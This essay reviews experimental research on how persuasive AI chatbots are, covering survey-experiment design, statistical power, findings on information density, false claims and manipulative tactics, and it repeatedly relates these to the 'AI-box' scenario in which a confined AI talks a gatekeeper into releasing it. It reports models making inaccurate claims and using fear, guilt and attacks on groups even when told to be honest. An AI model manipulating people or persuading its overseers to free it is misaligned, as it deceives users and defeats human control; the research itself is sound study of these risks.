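Such a test would have the same weaknesses as studies of mass persuasion, which also use current models and small stakes to study what future models could do when the stakes are high. If the model lost every game, believers would say that a superintelligence might have won, and if it won some, sceptics would say that the gatekeepers had only $100 to lose. This may have put researchers off, but researchers still run studies of mass persuasion because they learn more from an imperfect measurement than from a guess.

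Companies accept even rougher stand-ins when they test for other dangers. To judge whether GPT-4.5 could help someone build a nuclear weapon, OpenAI gave it 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, among other tests, and acknowledged that the lack of classified information limited its assessment. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) put nuclear and radiological risks among its research categories. Testing persuasion on a guarded mark or a stubborn volunteer would have been no rougher than these nuclear tests.

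The dates don't fit very well either, since Brundage and colleagues were worrying about mass persuasion in 2018, before there was a chatbot that anyone could usefully test on voters. Being able to test current models may explain why the research grew, but not why people started worrying about mass persuasion.

A weak test could still change what a careful laboratory does. If a current model won even three games out of 300 against people who had promised to refuse and stood to lose money, that would be a good reason not to let one person alone decide whether to release an AI.

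## Why did attitude-shift survey experiments become the standard test?

Researchers nearly always measure an AI's persuasiveness with an attitude-shift survey experiment, although they could run a cheap gatekeeper game with current models. The survey design is decades older than language models and has obvious advantages, but it is less clear whether researchers chose it because it was the best test or because it was the easiest.

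### How the design works

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a very large example, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant passed a short writing test, read a consent form that mentioned AI, and then saw one political issue chosen at random. They rated three statements about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words.

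The survey software then randomly assigned people either to talk to a language model instructed to persuade them or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rated the same statements again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although people could stop after two turns and still get paid.

Suppose the AI group ends with an average rating of 61 and the control group with 52, so the average treatment effect is 9 points. Because chance decided who talked to the AI, the two groups should have started with similar views, and the researchers can attribute the 9 points to the conversation. If they had compared only the AI group's ratings before and after, they couldn't have told how much of the change came from careless answers or from answering the same question twice.

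Papers usually report such effects in percentage points, but the term has two meanings. Hackenburg and colleagues use it for points on a 0 to 100 scale. Velez and colleagues use it for the share of people who support a policy, so someone who moves from neutral to mild support counts as a full convert. An effect of 10 percentage points could mean that everyone moved a tenth of the way along the scale, or that one person in ten became a supporter.

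To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers are spread. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a 9-point effect is 0.36 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues got an effect of that size from one openly persuasive conversation about a basic income, and one of 0.034 from eight weeks of covert persuasion. A drawback of this unit is that the same 9 points look bigger on a question where most people give similar answers.

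### What should the control group do?

The size of the effect also depends on what the AI conversation is compared with. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Support was about 20 percentage points higher among people who talked to the chatbots than among people who watched an unrelated video. A short video of a human advocate raised support by 13.5 points over the same baseline, so the chatbots raised it by only about 7 points more than the advocate did. The 20-point figure estimates how much a conversation moves someone who would otherwise hear nothing on the subject, while the 7-point figure estimates what a campaign would gain by replacing its adverts with chatbots.

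Other teams have used different controls. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group one-sided information cards, so their results measure the effect of talking to the model beyond that of reading a biased summary. Velez and colleagues had their control group chat with an AI about autumn, which accounts for any effect of simply having a pleasant conversation with a chatbot.

Even with a good control, results can be biased if people drop out unevenly. If those who find the chatbot annoying close the window, the people who remain will look more persuadable than the original group. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, and there was some evidence that the losses differed between groups. They repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original view, and the main results held.

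### How many people does a study need?

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but in any one study they will differ a little by chance. Researchers therefore need enough participants to tell a real effect from a chance difference. They usually aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists.

Let *n* be the number of people in each of two equal groups and *d* the true effect in standard deviations. The estimate has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(2/*n*). By the usual 5% standard, a result counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 in total. Setting *d* equal to 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving gives

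*n* ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.36 takes about 120 people in each group, while detecting an effect of 0.034 takes about 13,600. The second effect is roughly a tenth of the first, but it takes more than a hundred times as many people to detect because the required sample size is proportional to 1/*d*².

Asking for people's views beforehand means the study needs far fewer participants. Final answers vary mostly because people disagreed to begin with, and researchers can remove the part of that variation that earlier answers predict. If *r* is the correlation between the views before and after, the required number of participants falls to (1 − *r*²) times the original. With a correlation of 0.8, the two groups of 120 shrink to about 44 each, and the two groups of 13,600 to about 4,900 each.

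The field experiment by Velez and colleagues shows how much adjusting for earlier answers and other information can improve precision. With 2,566 people in the final comparison, a plain difference between groups would have had a standard error of about 0.040. With adjustment, they reported 0.018, which would otherwise have required almost five times as many people. Even so, the smallest effect they had an 80% chance of detecting with the usual two-sided test was about 0.05, somewhat larger than the one they found.

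These numbers give researchers a strong incentive to study large effects. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports paying participants $2.50 for a text conversation and the surrounding questions, which typically took just over nine minutes. At that rate, studying the larger effect would cost about $600 in participant pay, and studying the smaller one about $68,000. A researcher with a modest budget will prefer a forceful chatbot and a topic on which people are undecided.

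### From Army films to language models

By the 1930s, psychologists were measuring attitudes before and after a persuasive message. In *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children*, a 1933 study, children marked statements about Germans before and after seeing the film *Four Sons*. Their average score moved from 5.66 to 5.28 on a scale where lower numbers were more favourable.

The controlled version owes much to Carl Hovland, a Yale psychologist who first became known for studying memory and conditioned responses. According to the encyclopedia entry *Carl I. Hovland*, he spent most of his time from 1942 until his death in 1961 studying the effects of communication with research designs from experimental psychology. During the Second World War, he and his colleagues worked for the US Army, which wanted to know whether its *Why We Fight* films were convincing soldiers of the case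 for the war.

A 1949 article in *Items*, a publication of the Social Science Research Council, summarised the results. The films taught soldiers many facts but had a more limited effect on their opinions and little or no effect on their motivation. In one study, some opinion changes grew with time even as the men forgot the facts. The team also compared a one-sided argument with one that included points for the other side. The two-sided version worked better on men who had started out opposed, while the one-sided version worked better on less educated men who already agreed. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared ways of persuading, randomly giving their models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting facts.

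The Army kept asking which medium was better, much as AI companies now want to know which model is more persuasive. Hovland's team warned that comparing two media takes a large sample of films or broadcasts from each, just as it takes a large sample of soldiers. One unusually good film could make its whole medium look persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using 707 issues. Chen and colleagues ranked seven models using only two issues, so a model that happened to have a good argument about the minimum wage could have ranked too high.

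After the war Hovland continued this work at Yale. Hovland and Weiss (1951) varied whether a message came from a trustworthy source, and asked for people's opinions without mentioning the source, so that people wouldn't simply rate the source. Hovland and Weiss also checked whether the effect lasted.

Psychologists soon found a weakness in this research. In 1964 Leon Festinger discussed a colleague's complaint that researchers were showing changes in attitude without checking whether behaviour changed too. Festinger was sceptical at first, but couldn't think of a counterexample offhand. The same complaint applies to most studies of AI persuasion.

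Political scientists later put randomised experiments inside opinion surveys, which gave them much of a laboratory's control and a broader sample than the usual student volunteers. They worried about external validity, or whether the results hold outside the study. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) compared laboratory and field experiments directly in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, randomly assigning registered voters in one city to one or the other. By the time language models could write a decent political message, researchers had a standard design whose faults were well known.

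### The first studies of language models

CSET had surveyed people about GPT-3's messages in 2021, but Bai, Voelkel and colleagues adopted more of the political scientists' method in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025). Most of them worked in psychology and politics research groups at Stanford. They generated their first messages in October 2022 and registered their plan for the first experiment on 14 November, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

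In that experiment, 1,203 Americans read a message of about 200 words. Some read an argument for banning smoking in public places written by GPT-3, and others read one written by an ordinary person, who could win $100 for the most persuasive entry. A third group read a GPT-3 message that a person had picked from five. The control group read about an unrelated subject, such as the history of skiing. Two further experiments covered an assault weapons ban and four other policies, including a carbon tax.

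GPT-3's messages shifted people's attitudes by about 2 to 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, roughly as much as the human messages did. Bai and colleagues expected small effects and chose such a fine scale to detect them. In the first experiment, they also left out people whose support for the smoking ban was already near the maximum, since it had little room to rise. These are sensible ways to detect an effect, but the result then describes people whom a message could still move.

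Participants might also have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. Bai and colleagues thought this unlikely, because earlier research had found that it doesn't usually happen in online survey experiments. In their second experiment, about 94% of the people who read GPT-3's messages thought a human had written them, so few can have been trying to help show that AI is persuasive. They could still have felt that they were expected to change their answers after reading a persuasive message.

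Josh Goldstein, who had worked on CSET's report about influence operations, used a similar approach to compare propaganda written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. Anthropic cited his work and Bai and colleagues' as the closest to its own *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024). Its lead author, Esin Durmus, had earlier helped build a dataset of debates for language research, and another author, Jack Clark, had worked on the 2018 report on malicious use.

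Anthropic reduced the design to three steps. People rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it of about 250 words, written by a person or by Claude, and rated it again. The study had 3,832 participants and 56 claims. The researchers chose subjects on which people were less likely to have fixed opinions, such as the ethics of space exploration. Each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the last. Claude 3 Opus, the newest and largest model, did not differ from the human writers by a statistically significant amount.

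As a control, Anthropic showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their ratings barely changed, which suggests that they weren't answering at random. But the control doesn't rule out that people changed other ratings to seem open-minded. Somebody might shift by a point on a claim about companion chatbots for that reason, but not on the freezing point of water. The comparison between models is more reliable, since this effect should be about the same for all of them.

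Anthropic published most of these objections itself. It pointed out that people read a single argument in isolation, that most changed their rating by one point or not at all, and that nobody checked whether they acted differently later. It released its data and said it was studying persuasion in conversations.

Other researchers soon expanded the design. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) used single messages to compare 24 models of different sizes. Later studies used conversations, and were often run by people who had already been measuring how humans persuade each other about politics. Ben Tappin and Luke Hewitt, who worked with Hackenburg, had helped analyse a large archive of experiments that campaigns ran on their own messages. Joshua Kalla had run field experiments on door-to-door canvassing. These researchers could reuse most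 of their existing methods to test AI, replacing the leaflet or the canvasser with a chatbot.

### Why the design spread

Survey experiments are attractive partly because they pay each participant little, and partly because they can be built with existing software. Chen and colleagues ran their study in Qualtrics, a common survey program, with a chat window adapted from an existing research tool. Velez and colleagues, by contrast, needed a whole chatbot service with web search, voice input and a phone version.

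Speed also matters, because companies replace their models every few months. Chen and colleagues tested four models in August 2025, and when newer ones appeared, they ran a second experiment with 6,157 people that November. Publishing the results takes longer. Bai and colleagues collected their data in late 2022, but their final paper came out in July 2025, when GPT-3 was long out of date.

Ethics is a less clear explanation. University boards readily approve survey experiments because the topics are ordinary and participants agree to take part, and Yale exempted the study by Chen and colleagues from full review. But Yale and Columbia also exempted the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, even though its chatbot argued covertly. Ethics explains why nobody runs a real disinformation campaign as a test, but not why survey experiments are so much more common than field experiments.

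Survey experiments also produce a score for each model. Companies already rank models by test scores, so a persuasion score is easy to add. *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* have all published studies of this kind, and reviewers know what to ask for, such as a plan registered in advance. This familiarity probably encourages researchers to use the design, though it's hard to separate editors' preference for it from the quality of the work.

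Once a few teams had used the design, it became more useful to other teams. Chen and colleagues reused one of Hackenburg's prompts word for word to see whether it worked on other models. When a technical fault replaced one of their campaign videos with a blank page, they used an estimate from an earlier study with an almost identical set-up. But the estimate fell from 9.7 to 5.9 percentage points after they corrected for differences between the two groups of participants, so even very similar survey experiments don't necessarily give interchangeable numbers.

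### Other ways to measure persuasion

Replacing the human participants with a model is cheaper still. Bozdag (2025) and three co-authors offered *Persuade Me If You Can*, in which models try to persuade one another, as an alternative to slow and costly human studies. But a model may not respond as a person would. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* describes a check that gives simulated participants the starting beliefs of real ones and compares how the two groups respond. Such checks still depend on human experiments, and researchers would presumably have to repeat them as models and topics change.

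Researchers can also ask a model to judge how convincing an argument is. Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues took this approach in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, partly because it avoids experimenting on people. Anthropic tried it too, but the model's scores did not match human judgements well. The company suggested that models might favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires.

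The LessWrong post *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic?* called this failure good news, at least on its face, because a propagandist with a reliable judge could generate many messages and send only the best. Hackenburg and colleagues later built something similar by training a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the model chose from at least 12 candidates. This made smaller open models noticeably more persuasive but helped the leading commercial ones much less. Better automated tests of persuasion may therefore also make it easier to persuade people.

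Behavioural measures, such as the petitions and payments in the study by Akbulut and colleagues, address Festinger's complaint more directly. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) objected that most studies treat a change of mind as a single event. They had Italian adults talk to a model once a week for four weeks and say after each session how they would divide €100 between themselves and a charity. But the money was imaginary, and after dropouts the final data included only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered. Those who stayed for all four weeks may have been unusually patient or fond of chatbots.

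Field trials come closest to ordinary life, but they can't easily rank models. With the precision Velez and colleagues achieved, a trial would need about 2,800 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.034. Distinguishing between two persuasive models would take many more, because the difference between their effects would presumably be smaller.

| Method | Cost and speed | Ethical limits | Can it compare models? | Main weakness |
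|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment | A few dollars per person; weeks | Few, if the topics are harmless | Yes, easily | Participants have to hear the argument, and only report their views |
| Simulated users | Very cheap; hours | Almost none | Yes, but perhaps in the wrong order | A model may not react as people do |
| Automated judges | Very cheap; hours | Almost none | Only if the scores match human judgements | Judges may favour their own arguments |
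| Behavioural measures | Somewhat more than a survey | The stakes have to stay small | Yes | Small choices may not predict large ones |
| Field trials | Months, often with custom software | Covert persuasion needs care | Only with very large samples | Each trial covers few topics and models |

### Did researchers measure what was convenient?

The charge of convenience has some force, because most studies still use survey experiments even though the researchers who run them know they leave out something important. Anthropic said researchers needed to find out whether persuasive arguments affect what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues described a "critical bottleneck": outside a study, people may not choose to have long political conversations with an AI. Velez and colleagues noted that survey experiments guarantee a persuasive conversation that might not otherwise happen.

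Survey experiments with people remain the main source of evidence, even though simulated users and automated judges are cheaper, faster and easier to get past an ethics board. Convenience therefore can't be the only reason researchers use them. They seem to have chosen the cheapest method that still shows whether an AI changes a real person's mind, which is much easier to defend than choosing the cheapest method overall.

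The harm from mass persuasion depends on how many people have a persuasive conversation and how the conversation affects them. Survey experiments measure the effect, and random assignment gives much stronger evidence of cause and effect than observing social media does. It is reasonable to measure the effect first, just as researchers test whether a drug works in people who take it before asking how many will remember to. But the result is not a forecast of an election, because it doesn't measure how many people will have the conversation.

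Chatbots also make better experiments possible. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that language models remove many of the practical obstacles to persuasion research. Human canvassers get tired, improvise and differ from one another in what they say. A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations under one set of instructions and leave a record of every word. Researchers can then change one instruction and see what difference it makes.

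The worry about mass persuasion is older than these experiments, so their convenience can't explain where it came from. Convenience better explains what happened afterwards, because researchers publish more papers on a worry when they can steadily produce numbers about it.

The amount of information each participant provides may also help explain why the gatekeeper game never became a standard test. With a rating scale, testers learn something from every participant, including those who move only three points. A gatekeeper game produces one yes or no after two hours, and if nearly everyone refuses, testers learn very little from most games. Suppose one model wins 1% of its games and another wins 2%. To have an 80% chance of telling them apart, a tester would need about 2,300 games with each. At $20 an hour, the gatekeepers' pay alone would exceed $180,000. For about the same money, a tester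 could pay $2.50 each to as many people as Hackenburg and colleagues recruited to compare 19 models. The expense is a good reason for a company not to rank its models with the game, but a much weaker reason for nobody to run a few hundred games once to find out whether a current model ever wins.

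## What have the experiments found?

Immediately after a chat of about ten minutes with a persuasive AI, people's political views are typically about ten points closer to the AI's side on a 0-to-100 scale than those of people who had no such chat. Several large survey experiments broadly agree on this. They also give some idea of what makes the effect larger, whether skilled humans can match it, and how much of it remains months later.

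Three of the largest studies share a lead author, Kobi Hackenburg, and several other researchers, many of them from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Agreement among these three studies is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

### Size, training and personal details

Bigger models persuade better, but not by much. In their 2025 study in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models trained with different amounts of computation, the largest with more than ten thousand times as much as the smallest. Each tenfold increase added about 1.6 points to a model's effect. If that trend continued, a model trained with 100 times the computation of the leading models of early 2025 would have an effect only 3.2 points larger than their 10.6.

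Post-training, the later stage of training in which the developer shapes how a model behaves in conversation, made a bigger difference. The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably the same size. The version from August 2024 moved people by 8.6 points, and the one from March 2025 moved them by 11.8. The later version also beat GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had probably trained with several times as much computation.

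The team also tried to make models more persuasive. Training them to imitate thousands of successful conversations didn't help significantly. Having a second model choose among draft replies added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open models achieved without it, but only about 0.6 points for commercial models. With this help, a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, did about as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist who has downloaded an open model can keep using it even after a company bans them from its own service.

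Personalizing messages made them surprisingly little more persuasive. Fear of tailored propaganda had grown after 2016, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for claiming to have targeted voters individually, and the 2018 report on malicious use had treated cheap tailoring as a main danger of AI. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models each person's starting opinion and their reasons for it. Other versions also used details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalization added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. That might still matter to a campaign that reached millions of people, but a better prompt would add more.

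### Information density

The best prompt told the model to focus on facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and listening.

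Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the result to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions they tested, and 75% among the commercial models.

Many of the claims were wrong. The team fact-checked them mostly with another model, which it validated against professional fact-checkers, and rated 81% as accurate overall. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

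False claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. When models make false claims without being told to, a plausible explanation is that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones.

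Rand also worked on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Nature Asia (2025), the experiments ran during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Poland and Canada. Science News reported that brief chats moved potential voters in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less. Pro-Trump chatbots moved Kamala Harris's supporters towards Trump, and pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump's supporters towards Harris. Shifting these preferences is a harder test of persuasion than shifting opinions on an obscure policy, because most voters in a presidential election have heard a lot about both candidates.

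The shifts happened even though participants knew, according to a Nature Asia press release, that the AI would try to persuade them. But they had also agreed to the conversation, which most voters wouldn't. In a commentary quoted in the same release, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai were troubled that the models spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when instructed to be truthful.

Lin and colleagues tested how much facts matter by forbidding some of the chatbots to use them. Chen and colleagues objected that this might make a chatbot worse in other ways. In their own experiments, with 19,145 people, the facts-and-evidence prompt from the *Science* study didn't help overall. It seemed to help Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised the share of people on its side by 20 percentage points with the prompt and 17 without it. But OpenAI's GPT-5 raised that share by 11 points with the prompt and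 20 when the researchers simply asked it to persuade.

Chen and colleagues then had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. People changed their minds more when the chatbot suggested an action, such as phoning a state representative, but not when it gave more sources and numbers. That may be because chatbots suggest actions to people who are already being persuaded. The lack of a link with sources and numbers is a reason not to assume that denser information always persuades more. That pattern fits the models in the *Science* study well, but telling another model to give more information can make it less persuasive.

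The comparison between companies was more consistent. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 at 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 at 11.8. These averages have wide margins of error. The estimates for the minimum wage alone are more precise, and there Claude was six points ahead of Grok, too large a gap to attribute to chance. Some chatbots may therefore be noticeably more persuasive than others when users ask them about the same policy.

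### The contest with expert humans

A chatbot can produce a page of claims in a second, which no human can do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments that tested how much this difference matters. They ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policies by text with a human or an AI, and nobody told them which. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The models had the facts-and-evidence prompt. The table gives effects in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

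| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | The best of 1,154 online workers over four rounds | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least a semi-final in a major international competition; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

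The debaters included four world champions. They voted on which issues to argue, and they had a strong incentive to do well because the best of them won £1,000. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders, in case the averages hid a few exceptionally persuasive people, but none of these estimates was higher than the AI's.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by an estimated one point, which could easily be chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

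The coached debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held some of the models to roughly human speed and length, those models lost their lead over the debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 either way.

The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

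When the researchers restricted the AI's output, its effect fell. This is better evidence that information density makes AI persuasive than the *Science* study provided. But the restriction changed the speed, length and content of the messages at once, and a long, instant reply might also persuade people by impressing them or leaving them less time to think of objections. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which suggests that length alone doesn't explain the effect.

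Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied. Participants also felt they had learned about as much from false claims as from true ones.

The contest was fair in most respects, but it favored the AI because everyone had to type and nobody could paste in prepared answers. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or family doctor might have done better. The result applies most directly to campaigns that text voters, where a chatbot would have the same advantage in speed.

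### Why do some reviews find no difference?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* seems to contradict *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pooled studies that directly compared persuasive messages from models and people. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference is half a point and the upper end of the interval is about 2.3 points. A 2023 meta-analysis by Guanxiong Huang and Sai Wang also found AI no more persuasive than people on average.

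Older studies tested weaker models, which is probably part of the explanation. The type of test also matters. In a study of single written messages, such as the one with GPT-3 in 2022, people can take as long as they need, and both they and the AI write about 200 words. That removes the AI's advantages in speed and length, and in the expert contest the AI only tied when it lacked them. According to the meta-analysis, its average could also hide real differences between settings. AI may well be much better than people at fast text conversation and about equal to them at writing a leaflet.

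Researchers also disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. A smaller study could easily miss that difference. If the standard deviation is again 25 points, reliably detecting 3.6 points takes about 760 people in each group, without adjusting for their earlier answers.

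### How long does the effect last?

In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The expert contest had a longer follow-up. In September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, 2,782 of its participants rated the same policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

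About one-seventh of the AI's effect survived. The team had registered the original experiments in advance, but not this follow-up. They argued that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain if participants were only saying what the researchers wanted to hear. That is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained, but we can't infer much from it about the 11 that disappeared. Some of those may have been real changes of mind that faded, and others may have been politeness.

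Because the effect decays, a campaign chatbot that talked to voters in the last week might still have most of its effect on polling day, while one that talked to them the previous winter would have very little. Repeated conversations might renew the effect, but eight weeks of covert persuasion in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues produced only a small estimated shift.

### From opinions to actions

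The fourth experiment in the expert contest measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The AI's instructions were to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

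The AI's success is impressive because the canvassers knew both the charity and the job. But they were presumably used to speaking to people rather than typing, and £1 is a very small stake. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the AI that changes opinions most also changes behaviour most. Models tried to persuade 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

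The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, but both come from very few data points. With 15 points, an observed correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one from about −0.5 to 0.55, and with eight the range is wider. All eight strategies increased signing by similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points, so there was little variation for opinions to predict. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against a very close relationship than against a moderate one.

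The evidence about information is more convincing. Telling models to provide facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's opinions of a petition, but the least effective of the eight ways to get them to sign it. Helping people plan when and how they would act worked better, and a mixture of all the techniques worked best. Exploratory analyses suggested that the results for opinions and signing differed because the AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while it increased signing mostly among people who did.

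A company that ranks its models by how far they move people's ratings in a standard survey experiment could pick the model that is best at winning arguments and miss the one that is best at getting supporters to act. In an election, getting supporters to vote can matter as much as converting opponents.

### Manipulative tactics and their success

None of these results shows whether the AI persuaded people fairly. Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate that question from whether the AI persuaded people at all. They ran nine studies for Google DeepMind, one for each combination of three countries and three subjects. They measured how often a model used manipulative tactics, which they called its propensity, separately from its efficacy.

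Researchers gave two versions of Gemini 3 Pro the same hidden goals. They explicitly told one to use manipulative tactics and told the other not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. They counted the tactics in the conversations about public policy, where 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% of the second's. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and attacks on some other group.

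The more manipulative version was often no more successful than the other. On public policy, both versions strengthened or changed people's beliefs more than one-sided information cards did, but the two did not differ significantly. In the other subjects, the more manipulative version did better on a few measures, such as strengthening people's existing preference for an investment and reversing their preference between two food supplements.

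Results also varied by tactic. People were less likely to side with the model when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had attacked another group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the team didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. A model may appeal to fear because the person is already resisting, in which case the appeal didn't cause the failure to persuade.

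The results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where one version was worse than the information cards at strengthening people's preferences. Participants in India differed from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A single test in one country therefore can't establish how manipulative a general-purpose model is, which makes it hard for a company to set a threshold.

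The 8.8% is perhaps the most worrying figure, because it shows that a business could give a chatbot a sales target, tell it to be honest, and still get manipulative replies. But simply getting facts wrong isn't one of the eight tactics counted, so a chatbot could win an argument with 22 claims, seven of them false, and score zero for manipulation.

### What an average shift says about a gatekeeper

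In the expert contest, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans. A confined AI would have to change its gatekeeper's mind in a similar way, but the people in the contest only had to cross the middle of a rating scale, and many may have started close to it. They also discussed issues that the debaters had picked as the easiest to argue. The AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeeper knows the AI project well.

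The petition experiments are slightly reassuring about gatekeepers. Releasing an AI is an action, and the models were best at getting action from people who already agreed with them, unlike a gatekeeper who has resolved to refuse. Personal information helped the models only a little, which is weak evidence against the idea that each person has a special argument that a clever enough persuader could find. But current models may be bad at finding such arguments, and the gatekeeper claim is about a superintelligence.

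Warnings again gave only uneven protection. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 55.5% of shoppers chose a sponsored product after a warning, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without one. A reason to distrust the chatbot may work better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased. Neither experiment gave people a reason to resist no matter what the AI said.

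The experiments may also be measuring a different kind of persuasion from the one that worked in the AI-box games. The chatbots did well largely by producing more information than a person could. Human players in the games didn't have that advantage, and pinkgothic won by appealing to pity. A laboratory could remove much of a confined AI's advantage in volume by limiting it to 50 words every 90 seconds, but the AI could still appeal to pity.

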